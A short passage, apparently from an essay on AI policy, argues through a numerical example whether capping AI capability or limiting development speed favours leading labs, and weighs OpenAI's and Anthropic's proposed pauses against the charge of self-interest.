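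Whether the leaders gain depends a good deal on whether the limit applies to speed, which protects their lead, or to capability, which favours the followers. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some measure of capability, its rival scores 80, and both improve by 10 points a month, so the rival is two months behind. If everyone must stop at 110, the leader gets there in one month and the rival draws level in three. If everyone must instead work at half speed, the rival is still 20 points behind, but now needs four months to cover the distance.

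OpenAI proposed caps on capability, so the leading companies would lose most of their lead if the caps held for long enough. This is evidence against the charge of self-interest, as are Anthropic's 14-day wait, which applies only to a company in the lead, and its six-week delay, which no rival had promised to match. The companies have met at least part of the test Sacks set, though OpenAI's September pause followed an accident.

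A limit proposed out of self-interest could still be useful, since a rule can protect both the public and its author's profits. But the critics' suspicion is a good reason to let someone other than the leading companies decide how high the limit is. A company could answer the charge of self-interest most convincingly by accepting a limit below the best model it has already built.
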